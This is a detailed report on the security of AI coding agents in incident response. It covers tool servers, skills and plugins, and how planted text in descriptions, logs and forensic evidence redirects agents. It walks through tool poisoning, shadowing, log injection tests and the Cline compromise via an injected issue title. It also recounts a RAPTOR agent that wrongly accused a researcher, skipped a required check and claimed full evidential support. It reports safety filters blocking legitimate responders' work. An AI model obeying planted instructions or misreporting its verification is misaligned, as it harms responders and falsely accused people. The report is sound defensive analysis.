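# Security of AI coding agents used in incident response: tool supply chains and vetting

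## Incident response, coding agents and the packages that extend them

Incident response is the work of investigating, stopping and recovering from an intrusion into an organisation's computers, including one that seems about to happen. Security teams have begun to hand parts of this work to coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in which a language model reads files, runs commands and calls other software until it has finished a task. A newly installed agent can already use the command line, but it usually needs add-ons to search a company's logs or analyse a captured copy of a machine's memory. People outside the security team often write these add-ons, which then run with the responder's access. That access is unusually wide during an incident, because a responder has to be able to look anywhere and disconnect machines.

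### What responders do

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, takes its definition of an incident from federal law. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, harms or is about to harm the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system. A violation of law or security policy, or an imminent threat of one, also counts.

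Incident response starts with detection, when a sign such as an alert or an employee's report of an odd login suggests that something is wrong. In analysis, responders confirm that the incident is real and work out which machines and accounts the intruder has reached. Containment limits the damage, for instance by taking a machine off the network or cancelling a stolen password. Eradication removes whatever the intruder left behind, including any way back in, and fixes the weakness that let them in. In recovery, the team checks the cleaned systems, returns them to service and monitors them for a while.

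NIST's 2012 guide drew these stages as one circle, with preparation before them and a review afterwards. Nelson and colleagues say they redrew it because a response then usually ended within a day or two, while recovery now often takes weeks or months. *Dynamic Incident Response* (Wright, 2026) treats the work as a loop that the team repeats as new findings come in. Software that a team connects on the first night may therefore still be connected a month later.

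Three kinds of tool do most of the looking. A log store collects the records that servers, firewalls and login systems write as they run, so that a responder can search them all in one place and see, say, which machines a stolen account logged in to last week. The trade name is SIEM, for security information and event management. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) works on the single machine: a small program on each laptop and server records which processes start and what they connect to, and reports to a central console. From that console a responder can also act, by killing a process or isolating the machine. (Vendors call the small program an agent as well, which has nothing to do with language models.)

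The third is digital forensics, the examination of evidence from a machine by methods that can withstand later challenge. *Introducing Protocol SIFT*, by Rob T. Lee (writing as robtlee73) of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives a typical example. The examiner starts from a memory dump, a copy of the contents of a computer's working memory. One command prints the operating system's own list of processes, and another searches the raw memory for traces of processes. An entry that appears only in the second output is a classic sign of a hidden process. The examiner then looks up the process's network connections, checks it for injected code and extracts the program for closer study. Each step has its own command and syntax, and people working at three in the morning make syntax mistakes. Lee connected Claude Code to more than 200 forensic tools largely for that reason.

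### The loop of a coding agent

On its own a language model only produces text. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes what this means for the user, who has to serve as the model's hands: the model lists steps, the person carries them out one by one, and the model guesses at whatever it cannot see. A coding agent takes out the go-between. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, goes through the cycle in OpenAI's program, and the one in Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* is much the same:

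1. The harness, which is the ordinary program around the model, puts together a prompt. The prompt holds standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request.
2. The model produces either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a shell command that lists running processes.
3. The harness runs the tool call.
4. The harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

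The cycle ends when the model produces an answer without calling another tool. One user request can set off hundreds of calls before that happens.

The model can act on the computer only through the harness, and all its information about the case comes from the prompt, a single sequence that contains the responder's instructions, the tool descriptions and the contents of a suspicious file. Codex labels the messages in that sequence with roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight the model should give each one. These labels influence the model but cannot force it to ignore an instruction that appears in a log file.

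A coding agent's access depends on who started it. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any command its user could run, subject to the permission rules that the user or the organisation has set.

The prompt also has a maximum length. When a long session nears it, both programs replace the conversation with a shorter version, and Anthropic warns that this may remove detailed instructions from early in the session. An instruction given at 1 a.m. not to restart a certain server may be gone by 4 a.m. Anthropic advises keeping lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file that the harness loads into every session.

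### Where tool servers, skills and plugins enter

A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, usually over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The harness requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments it accepts. The model picks a tool based on those descriptions. The harness sends the call, the server does the work on the same computer or a remote one, and the result goes back into the prompt. Whoever wrote the server therefore supplies text that the model reads before and after the call, as well as the code that runs in between.

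The two programs load that text differently. Codex, as Bolin described it in January 2026, sends the tool definitions with its request to the model. Claude Code by default loads only the tool names and the server's general instructions, and fetches a full definition when the model needs it. Bolin also notes that Codex's sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools from MCP servers run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

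The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also requires the harness to distrust tool annotations, the optional notes on how a tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. It does not specify how a team should decide which servers to trust.

A skill can do without a program altogether. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, it is a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters and goes on to instructions in free form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. The agent loads all this in stages:

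- At startup only the name and description go into the prompt, about 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- When the agent activates the skill for a task, the whole of SKILL.md follows.
- Other files load only when the task requires them, and scripts are there for the agent to run.

A skill enters the loop as text at step 1, and any script it carries enters as code at step 3. An experimental field in SKILL.md lets the author mark tools as approved in advance, though not every agent supports it. A tool server returns output, such as log search results, for the model to read and judge, while a skill gives the model instructions to follow, so the author of a hostile skill hardly needs to trick the model into obeying them.

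A plugin is an installable bundle of such things. According to Anthropic, a Claude Code plugin can hold skills, tool-server settings, definitions of helper agents, and hooks. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments, such as after every file edit, regardless of what the model chooses to do. An enabled plugin is part of every session, even when nobody uses it. It runs with the user's permissions; in Anthropic's words, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you". Anthropic also notes that a plugin can declare that it depends on other plugins, which Claude Code installs along with it, so someone who picks one component may end up with several.

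This report uses "component" for all of these, as well as for editor extensions and the underlying programs that an agent depends on. People find components in public catalogues called registries or marketplaces. A Claude Code marketplace is only a list of plugins and the places to fetch them from. Anthropic sorts marketplaces into official, community and third-party, with third-party covering everything else, including catalogues that a company's own staff maintain. The tier shows who runs the catalogue but does not guarantee that the code is safe, since a plugin from any tier can run with the user's privileges.

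A component may come from the vendor of the SIEM or EDR product, a volunteer with a public code repository, or a colleague. Building a tool server takes some programming, but a text editor is enough to write a skill.

### Prompt injection meets the supply chain

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model follows as if its user had written it. An intruder who expects a language model to read the logs can attempt this by getting instructions into a log entry. The attack can work because the model receives evidence and instructions in the same stream.

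A software supply-chain attack reaches the victim through a supplier. Nelson and colleagues include one among their example incidents, in which an attacker compromises a vendor's software before it goes out to customers. The customers then install it themselves, sometimes with administrator rights.

Malicious instructions in a code library's documentation used to do harm only if a person read them and was fooled. A coding agent also reads documentation, and can act on it within seconds. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, by Gumbley and Ryan, describes this risk for software developers. A compromised tool server, rules file (standing instructions for the agent, much like CLAUDE.md) or library can feed the agent instructions, which the agent then carries out with the developer's elevated privileges. Gumbley and Ryan recommend vetting tool servers and rules files as one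 would vet a library. That is sensible, but checks on libraries mostly look for malicious or vulnerable code, and a skill can be dangerous without containing any.

In the familiar kind of attack, the harm is in the code. For example, a log-search server could return correct results while sending a copy of every query to an attacker. An attack can also work through text alone. The instructions in a forensics skill could tell the agent to upload each memory dump to an attacker's address before analysing it. The skill's folder would contain no malware, because the agent would use an ordinary upload command already on the machine. Other attacks combine text and code. The instructions tell the agent to run a setup script with administrator rights, and the script, which looks like routine installation, downloads the malicious code later. A reviewer who checks only the code or only the text might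 miss this kind of attack.

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to consider that an outside service provider with privileged access to their systems might be compromised. A component with a responder's access deserves at least as much suspicion. The author of a free skill, unlike a service provider, has usually signed no contract.

### A hypothetical case: the build server

In this hypothetical case, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software raises an alert at two in the morning because a process on a company's build server has opened a connection to an address nobody recognises. The build server turns source code into the software that customers install. Build servers commonly hold passwords and signing keys, and an intruder who controls one may be able to alter the product, which would start a supply-chain attack on the company's customers.

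One responder is on call. She opens a coding agent on her workstation with three components attached:

- A log-search server, which passes the agent's queries to the SIEM. A volunteer maintains it in a public repository, and a colleague installed it some months ago.
- An endpoint server, which reads from the EDR console and can also isolate machines. The EDR vendor publishes it.
- A memory-forensics skill, a page of instructions and two scripts. She downloaded it from a public registry twenty minutes ago, because she could not remember the commands.

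She asks the agent to find out whether the process is hostile and what else it has reached. The task matches the skill's description, so the skill's full instructions go into the prompt, and the agent runs one of its scripts on a memory dump that may well contain some of those signing keys. The output points to a suspicious account. The agent looks it up through the log-search server and gets back a few hundred lines, some containing text that the intruder chose. It then requests the isolation of two more machines through the endpoint server. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's undo function covers changes to files and cannot reverse actions on remote systems, so it would not help if isolating the machines turned out to be a mistake.

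If the components do only what their descriptions claim, they have saved her a lot of typing. If one of them does something else as well, a stranger may be reading the evidence, influencing what she believes about it, or choosing which machines go offline. She can't examine the components properly at that hour. What would she, or a colleague working during the day, need to know about all three before trusting them with the case?

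## What responders let coding agents read and do

In the build-server case, one component worked on a copied memory dump, another searched live logs, and the third could take machines off the network. Responders and security vendors have published accounts of coding agents with each of these kinds of access, and of agents that could also create machines in a cloud account. Most of these accounts come from the people who built the tools. They explain well how the tools work but are much weaker on how often the results are wrong.

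### Protocol SIFT

Lee's Protocol SIFT pairs Claude Code with forensic tools. It runs on the SIFT Workstation, a free collection of forensic programs that Lee built in 2007 and that SANS maintains. The examiner makes a request in plain language, such as to find hidden processes in a memory image, and the agent chooses the commands, runs them and writes up the output.

Lee (robtlee73) forbids the model to read raw evidence. An established forensic tool must produce each piece of evidence, and the model may only interpret the tool's output. The set-up also logs the model version, the prompt, the tool and its raw output so that an examiner can compare a finding with its source. When a command fails, a hook makes the agent read the error and try another approach until it finishes or can report what is blocking it. As a result, the agent will run commands that nobody specifically requested on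 a machine that holds evidence.

For a demonstration in 2026, Lee gave Claude Code root access, or unrestricted control of the analysis machine, and told it to "find evil". A conference digest of the talk, *SIFT* (Lee, 2026), reports that the full analysis took 14 minutes and 27 seconds, against two to three days for human analysts, and was 100 per cent accurate. Lee knew the right answers because he had broken into the examined system himself, but one machine prepared by the presenter gives little idea of how often the agent would miss or invent something in someone else's case. The estimate for human analysts also varies: SANS describes a 14-minute run at the RSA Conference as work that usually takes an analyst a day. Lee's own abstract, *I Gave Claude Code R00t on the DFIR SIFT Workstation*, is more modest, saying the audience will see it work "Mostly".

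Lee tried Protocol SIFT with more than 40 students, and about two-thirds of them reached findings noticeably faster. The rest struggled because they had typed the same commands for ten years and found it harder to explain what they wanted. Lee warns that the model can overstate its confidence and sometimes guesses at unfamiliar file formats.

vinayvobbili, an entrant in SANS's Find Evil! contest, reports in *find-evil* that Protocol SIFT invents indicators of compromise (addresses, file fingerprints and other marks of an intruder) when the model skims 50,000 lines of tool output. Lee's rule does not prevent this, because the model can misread correct output.

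SANS says that it has not validated Protocol SIFT for forensic soundness or evidentiary reliability, and that the system "is not admissible in court". Lee promises court-admissible evidence in the subtitle of his introduction, but a team should go by the SANS statement.

The work requires only copies of evidence and permission to run forensic programs on them. Root access goes well beyond that. A hostile component with root could read every other case on the workstation and edit the logs of its own actions.

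### Hugging Face and the 17,000 events

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on a processing server, and from there collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI later reported in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that its own agents had likely carried out the attack.

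A language model that sorts security alerts helped the company notice the intrusion. The company's responders then ran analysis agents over the log of the attacker's actions, which held more than 17,000 events. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys.

Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the days such work usually takes. The claim is believable, since one person spending ten seconds on each entry would need about 47 hours to read the log once. But the company published no error rate and no comparison with a human analysis of the same log.

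Hugging Face's responders first tried commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests, which were full of real attack commands and exploit code. The filters could not distinguish responders from attackers. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the log, with the credentials it mentioned, inside Hugging Face. The company now advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

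Hugging Face did not name the providers, so outsiders cannot check how the refusals came about. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs described a similar problem in SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*. He said he still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models more often block legitimate analysis of exploit code.

### Live alerts, endpoints and cloud accounts

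Elastic, which sells a SIEM, offers a tool server called the Security MCP App. An agent in Claude Desktop, Cursor or a similar program can use it to fetch and classify alerts, search the log store, tune detection rules and open cases. The server comes with skills that describe when the model should use each tool. The agent makes its changes in the real system, through the same interfaces the product uses.

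Elastic's own security team also connects its agent to tool servers for Slack (workplace chat), Jira (a task tracker) and its cloud platforms. When an alert comes in, the agent can check whether colleagues have been discussing an outage or a planned change. After an analyst approves the result, the agent comments on the case, posts a summary to Slack and closes the alerts. For odd activity in a cloud account, Elastic says the agent closes or escalates the alert after checking these sources "in seconds", and does not mention approval. The speed is Elastic's claim about its own product.

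An intruder with one employee's chat login could post a message falsely claiming that the build server is undergoing planned maintenance, and the agent might accept this as the explanation for an alert. The message would not need hidden instructions to the model, and a tired analyst might believe it too.

Some tools go further and give agents access to the computers themselves. Velociraptor is a program that collects forensic data from many machines at once, through a small client on each. On 28 September 2026, the security company InfoGuard released velociraptor-skills, a set of eight skills for it. One connects the agent to a live Velociraptor server and runs queries there. Another collects data from a single machine, a third hunts for the same traces across Windows, Linux and macOS machines, and a fourth installs forensic software.

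*AI Ate My Velociraptor* (InfoGuard Labs, 2026) explains that the skills work through vraptor, a Python program the agent runs from the command line. InfoGuard chose this over a tool server to use fewer tokens and to get analysis notes in a standard form. The choice also affects security, because Codex's sandbox can restrict a shell command such as vraptor but not a tool server. However, the team still has to open the sandbox for the valuable connection, from vraptor to the Velociraptor server.

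To install the skills, a responder downloads a public repository and runs its installation script. She then gives vraptor a file of Velociraptor credentials or lets it help retrieve one over SSH. InfoGuard built the original version for an environment with several Velociraptor servers, each saved under its own name, so one workstation may hold credentials for several networks. The company developed the skills with Codex and has not tested them thoroughly with Claude. Because evidence can contain text meant to redirect the agent, InfoGuard recommends a sandbox, narrow credentials, restricted network access and explicit approval for sensitive actions.

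Botelho (2026), in *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2*, went as far as a cloud account. Botelho works for LimaCharlie, a security vendor whose version of Claude Code comes with plugins, skills and command-line tools for several cloud providers. He gave the agent a malware sample and had it do the following:

1. Analyse the sample and write eight detection rules.
2. Create a Windows machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud and install LimaCharlie's EDR sensor on it.
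3. Run the malware there and see which rules raised an alert.
4. Correct the rules that had failed and test again.

Four of the eight rules failed in the first run, and all eight worked after the agent corrected them. But the agent made the corrections using the same sample that had exposed the faults, so the second result does not show whether the rules would catch a variant. The cloud bill was about 36 cents. More important than the score, Botelho worked in a separate LimaCharlie organisation and deleted it afterwards, which made any leaked keys worthless. A responder who gives an agent her ordinary cloud login during an incident does not have this protection.

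### What a hostile component could do at each level

The table sorts these uses by the most powerful thing the agent has to do. The right-hand column shows what a hostile component could do with the same access.

| Level of access | Example | What a hostile component could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read copied evidence | Protocol SIFT; the log analysis at Hugging Face | Send memory dumps and logs to an outsider; pick out the passwords and keys in them; leave out or invent findings |
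| Query live logs and alerts | The tool server from Elastic | Tell the intruder what the team has found so far; drop the intruder's entries from search results; close real alerts, if it may also write |
| Run commands on endpoints | velociraptor-skills | Install malware on many machines at once; delete traces; cut off healthy machines and leave infected ones connected |
| Change accounts or cloud settings | The malware test by Botelho | Create an administrator account for the intruder; switch off logging; delete backups; lock out the responders |

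The levels in the table are not fully separate, since a component on the responder's workstation can usually reach whatever else she keeps there. A memory-forensics skill may need only a memory image, but if she has also saved her login for the EDR console on that machine, a malicious script in the skill could use it to reach the third level. The evidence alone can also be enough to reach a higher level, because a memory dump from a build server may contain a cloud administrator's password.

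### How an issue title led to a bad release of Cline

The clearest public record of an agent working on a real incident involves another coding agent, the open-source Cline. People install its command-line version from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, somebody published version 2.3.0 without Cline's permission. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the only substantive change was an added installation script, which installed OpenClaw, a separate and legitimate AI agent. Cline replaced the version after about eight hours, by which time people had downloaded it some 4,000 times, according to Likhith (2026) of the security company StepSecurity.

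The weakness went back to December 2025, when Cline automated the first reading of bug reports. The route from a bug report to a release had four steps:

1. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, as GitHub calls a bug report or request, on Cline's page. An automated workflow then started Claude, which could run shell commands, to sort it.
2. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. A title worded as an instruction could get Claude to install a package of the attacker's choosing, and the package's installation script would run the attacker's code.
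3. This workflow could not publish anything, but it shared a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly versions. The attacker could push the genuine files out by filling the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, and put altered files in their place.
4. The nightly workflow would load the altered files and run the attacker's code next to Cline's publishing tokens, the secret keys that allow their holder to release new versions.

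The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness and reported it to Cline privately on 1 January 2026. He describes it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Cline did nothing until he made it public on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within half an hour. It also began replacing its tokens but deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it checked showed no active tokens.

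The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. Six days later, somebody used the token that still worked.

Cline's command-line program is a component as the term is used here. A responder who installed it that morning would also have had a second agent on her workstation, one she had not chosen to install.

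### RAPTOR names the wrong person

Michael Bargury, a security researcher, used RAPTOR, a security framework that he and three others had built on Claude Code, to investigate who had published the package. He put the session online as *Claude Code transcript* (2026). The agent could run shell commands on his computer, use the internet and, with a Google Cloud login, search GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. It had no access to Cline's systems and examined only public data, which is close to the lowest level of access in the table.

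Bargury gave it a link to Cline's security advisory and asked who had pushed the malicious commit (a saved change to the source code) and what else they had done. The investigation then went as follows:

1. A skill supplied the procedure: collect evidence, form a hypothesis, verify the evidence, check the hypothesis, write the report. Claude Code ran a start-up script that the skill described as already approved.
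2. Five helper agents searched different sources in parallel. One went through all 28,988 commits in Cline's repository and found no version 2.3.0. Another found that somebody had uploaded the package from a file on their own machine. The malicious commit in Bargury's question was therefore not behind the release at all.
3. The main agent read Khan's article and sent helpers to find out whether he had published the package himself. They found no activity by his known account in Cline's repository. One helper still labelled the idea "partially confirmed", with high confidence.
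4. The main agent asked a further helper for a hypothesis. Its request already contained, as a "key finding", that Khan had staged the release as a demonstration. The hypothesis came back saying the same.
5. A checking agent rejected it. Six of the cited pieces of evidence did not exist, and the hypothesis treated reporting a flaw as carrying out the attack. A second version offered three possible explanations. The checker rejected that one too, because the new evidence was missing from the main file and nobody had verified it.
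6. The main agent merged the evidence files, which then held 2,962 items, and went on to the report, apparently without a third check. It never carried out the separate verification that the skill required.

The finished report named Khan as the main actor with high confidence, although the evidence had never supported this. It also stated that evidence backed every claim.

Bargury asked to see the article that Khan had supposedly published on 1 January. The agent admitted that there was none, and that the report had confused Khan's private warning with his public article of 9 February. Bargury then asked how the agent knew that Cline had ignored the warnings. Its only source was Khan's article, but it had presented his account as established fact. Cline's post-mortem later confirmed the January warning and the lack of a response.

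The agent withdrew its accusation after Khan replied. He said that two accounts in the evidence were his and that he had used them for tests on his own copy of the repository. He said a third account, which had opened the hostile issue on Cline's real page, was not his. The agent then suggested that a stranger had copied the attack from Khan's article, before noticing that the issue was twelve days older than the article. Further searching showed that Khan's test copy had been public in early January, so somebody could have found the method there.

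The final report, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), attributes the attack to an unknown person behind the third account and states with high confidence that this person published the bad package. The corrected report in *Claude Code transcript* had left open who published it, since someone else might have obtained the stolen tokens. That fits the evidence better, because nothing in the record ties the third account to the upload on 17 February. Cline's post-mortem says only that a third party used the token, and credits Khan with finding the flaw.

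In his first post, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, Bargury wrote that he had the indicators and the malicious user within five minutes. The file times in *Claude Code transcript* support this timing only for the first indicators. The evidence file containing the third account's name dates from about half an hour into the session, and the agent was still adding evidence after an hour and a half. The search was quick for its size, but the first report based on it was wrong on the main question.

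shavvheen, in *Using Claude Code or Codex for Forensic Investigation and Cyber Incident Response*, describes the same mixture from practice. The agents speed up timelines and evidence review, and they also produce confident conclusions that the evidence does not support. Inside a company, such a conclusion could cost an innocent employee their account or their job.

Nobody had tampered with RAPTOR, but a hostile skill could have produced the same report by steering the hypothesis towards a chosen person and skipping the check. Someone who saw only the finished report could not have told whether it resulted from a mistake or sabotage. The published log lets readers trace the mistake to a leading request and a missing step.

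### Where an incident differs from ordinary development

Developers also run coding agents with wide access, and a hostile component on a developer's laptop can steal source code and passwords. During an incident, the same component could steal more, and a mistake would be harder to undo.

An investigation brings together secrets that a company normally keeps apart. The log at Hugging Face included references to credentials from several clusters. A single case folder on a responder's workstation may hold memory captured from the build server, login records for the whole staff and the key to the EDR console. It may also hold the team's notes on what it knows about the intruder, which may be as useful to the intruder as the passwords.

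Responders also face an opponent who can react to them. Someone who plants a malicious package in a registry usually does not know who will install it, but an intruder in a network knows which company is investigating, can guess which tools it uses and can write to some of the logs that the agent will read. The attacker at Hugging Face left decoys. The person who opened the hostile issue at Cline closed it within six minutes, changed its title to "user error" and later deleted scripts that would have shown what the code did.

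Responders also have little time to vet tools. SANS says an intruder can get from first entry to full control of a company's Windows network in eight minutes, though it gives no source for the figure. A developer who has doubts about a new plugin can wait a few days, but a responder who needs a tool immediately will be tempted to install whatever the registry offers. The bad version of Cline was available for only about eight hours, so waiting a day would have avoided it.

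Finally, responders have to keep the evidence unchanged. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file that an agent ruins, but the working memory of a running computer has no earlier version to restore, and every command an agent runs there changes a little of it. For files, AppliedIR's *User Guide*, for a system in which agents work on forensic cases, tells examiners to register each piece of evidence before analysis. The system stores a hash, a fingerprint that will no longer match the file if anyone alters it, and records who opened the evidence and who approved what.

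Such records matter more with an agent than with a fixed script, because a second run may not repeat the first. Botelho gave Claude the same sample and the same prompts several times and never got identical output. If a team later learns that a component it used was malicious, it will have to work out which findings passed through that component. It can't rely on a log from a machine where the component had root access, because the component could have rewritten the log.

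## Tool servers and the three ways they can compromise an agent

Two of the three components in the build-server case, the volunteer's log-search server and the vendor's endpoint server, are tool servers. A tool server affects an agent through its tool descriptions, the output it returns and the code it runs. An attacker can exploit any of these, and can exploit the output even when the server is legitimate and works correctly.

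### A connection from start to finish

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, a security test of tool servers on the public internet, describes how a connection works under the Model Context Protocol (MCP):

1. The harness starts the server or connects to it. A local server is a program on the responder's own computer. The harness launches it and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the text streams that every command-line program has. This is the STDIO transport. The harness reaches a remote server over the web.
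2. The harness and the server exchange version numbers and lists of the features they support.
3. The harness requests the list of tools and loads some or all of their descriptions into the prompt.
4. The model requests a call, the server runs the matching code, and the harness adds the result to the prompt.

A local server's code starts running before the model reads anything. Besides descriptions and results, servers have two less familiar ways to reach the model. They can supply prompts, which the harness inserts word for word, and they can request text from the agent's model.

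### Orders hidden in a description

A tool description is supposed to influence the model. A legitimate description of a log-search tool, for example, might advise the agent to use it for login records and always give a time range. Tool poisoning puts hostile instructions in the description. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can work because the model treats the description as trusted context. The agent doesn't have to call the poisoned tool, because the model reads the description as soon as the harness loads it.

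Suppose the description of the log-search tool required the agent to add a short summary of the case to every query, supposedly to improve the results. The searches would still work, and whoever controlled the server would receive a running account of the investigation. The responder might never notice, because few people read tool descriptions and an approval request may show only the tool's name and arguments.

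One server's text can also change how the agent uses another server, an attack called shadowing. This works because the harness puts the descriptions from all connected servers into one prompt. For example, the log-search server's description could claim that certain machines are too important to isolate and must stay connected. The agent would then not ask the endpoint server to isolate them. Inspecting the endpoint server would reveal nothing wrong, because the instruction is in the log-search server's description.

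By default, Claude Code loads a tool's full definition only when the model needs it, so a poisoned description stays out of sessions that don't need the tool. An attacker could get around this by putting the hostile text in the server's general instructions, which Claude Code loads at the start of a session.

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites Hasan and colleagues, who examined 1,899 open-source servers and reported tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent. That figure comes from analysing code and does not show how often a model would have obeyed the poisoned descriptions, or whether anyone wrote them with bad intent.

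Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and traced every attack on an agent's tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion". A principal is a party whose orders the agent is supposed to follow. In one example, a malicious server looks legitimate to the agent and steals data through instructions in its descriptions. Chu classified all the papers alone, so the finding of a single cause may partly reflect how Chu classified them. Still, the explanation fits poisoning and shadowing, in which the agent treats a stranger's text as an order from the responder.

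### Honest servers that return an intruder's words

A server with harmless tool descriptions and sound code can still return text that an attacker wrote. In an ordinary coding task, the attacker must first get that text into a web page or document that the agent happens to read. In an incident, the evidence the agent reads usually contains the intruder's text already, because the attack left it there.

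A web server records the address each visitor requests and the browser name sent with the request. A login system may record the user name from a failed attempt, even if no such user exists. Malware authors choose the names of their files and processes and the strings inside their programs, and an attacker writes every word of a phishing email. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that in cloud storage, whoever requests a file supplies the name that goes into the log. The cloud provider is right to record it exactly, since an altered log would be poor evidence.

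*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that a single web request can carry both an attack on the website and a message to the model that later reads the log. The intruder therefore needs no separate step to deliver the message.

A person checking the agent's work may not see the same text as the model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) calls this a perception gap. White text on a white page in a PDF is invisible to an examiner who opens the document, but a forensic tool extracts it and passes it to the model. The reverse happens with a picture of text, which the examiner can read but a model that accepts only text cannot.

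Breitinger and colleagues also distinguish planted instructions from planted false claims. A forged chat message that gives the suspect an alibi contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss it. The same sentence can be either, depending on who reads it. A human examiner would treat a note saying that someone has already cleared a folder as a claim to check, while a model may treat it as an instruction to skip the folder.

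### How planted text changes a verdict

Pandey and Bhujang tested how such text affects a model that only reads logs and cannot act. For each test, they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and planted a message in one field of each of those 120. They then asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the entries, summarise them or recommend a response.

A blunt order to ignore previous instructions never got the model to classify an attack as harmless, but a false claim to come from the security team's administrator succeeded 68 per cent of the time. The model did worse when writing summaries. When the planted text imitated the end of the log and added a harmless verdict, 96 per cent of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Hardly any of these summaries used a label such as "benign", so a check for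 such labels would have missed nearly all of the failures.

The researchers tried three defences. They marked each field as untrusted data, added a filter for suspicious phrases, or kept the markings and restricted the model to a few fixed answers. Across all tasks and types of message, the attacks' average success rate was 26.6 per cent without a defence and 11.8 per cent with fixed answers, the best result. These averages make the defences look more effective than they are, because they include kinds of message that almost never worked even without a defence. An attacker would use the imitation log ending, which still spoiled 38 per cent of summaries under fixed answers. For its Velociraptor skills, InfoGuard Labs recommends validating the structure of an agent's output. This can help catch malformed results, but not a false verdict with a valid structure.

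The logs were artificial and gpt-4o-mini is an old, small model, so these percentages will not apply to current models. But the experiment shows that an agent can mislead a responder even without tools.

### How planted text leads to commands

The damage can be greater when the agent can run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 attacks in cloud logs, build output and error reports. Some were obvious, and others looked like routine repair advice with a made-up procedure number. Eight models investigated the records using tools that could read them and run commands. The test harness intercepted each command, so none ran. Shah tested each model on each attack five times, for 160 trials per model.

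| Model | Issued the planted command word for word | Issued any dangerous command | Noticed the attack | Issued the planted command when told only to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0 of 160 | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 10 of 160 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 15 of 160 | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 14 of 160 | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 16 of 160 | 0% |
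| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 34 of 160 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 128 of 160 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 115 of 160 | 0% |

Models sometimes helped with an attack even after identifying it. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified one planted command as suspicious and removed the address it would have sent data to, but issued the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system. Devstral justified a planted command, which widened an account's permissions, as a fix documented in the logs.

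The column for any dangerous command may include commands that the attack did not cause. Shah also gave the models ten harmless records, and Claude Opus 4.6 issued a dangerous command in 18 per cent of those trials, so its 15.6 per cent under attack is no evidence that the attacker influenced it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued one on the harmless records, so its 19.4 per cent is stronger evidence of influence. Llama issued one in 44 per cent of the harmless trials. Such a model is dangerous during an incident even if nobody has planted anything, because old logs are full of commands that somebody once had a good reason to run.

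An instruction to report and not carry out fixes almost completely stopped most models from carrying them out. The instruction is easy to add and a team should use it, but it protects only against commands, and the summaries in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment went wrong even though no commands were involved.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, attacked agents that look after whole systems. Their attacker has no account and no inside knowledge, only access to a public website. The attack has three stages:

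1. The attacker sends faulty requests to the site, with a message in every field that the site might log. The message offers a believable cause for the errors and a harmful repair.
2. The flood of errors sets off an alert, and the alert starts the agent. The attacker has thus chosen when the agent will look, as well as some of what it will find.
3. The agent reads the logs, accepts the explanation and recommends or makes the repair. In the experiments this meant adding the attacker's software source, going back to a version with known holes or weakening a security setting.

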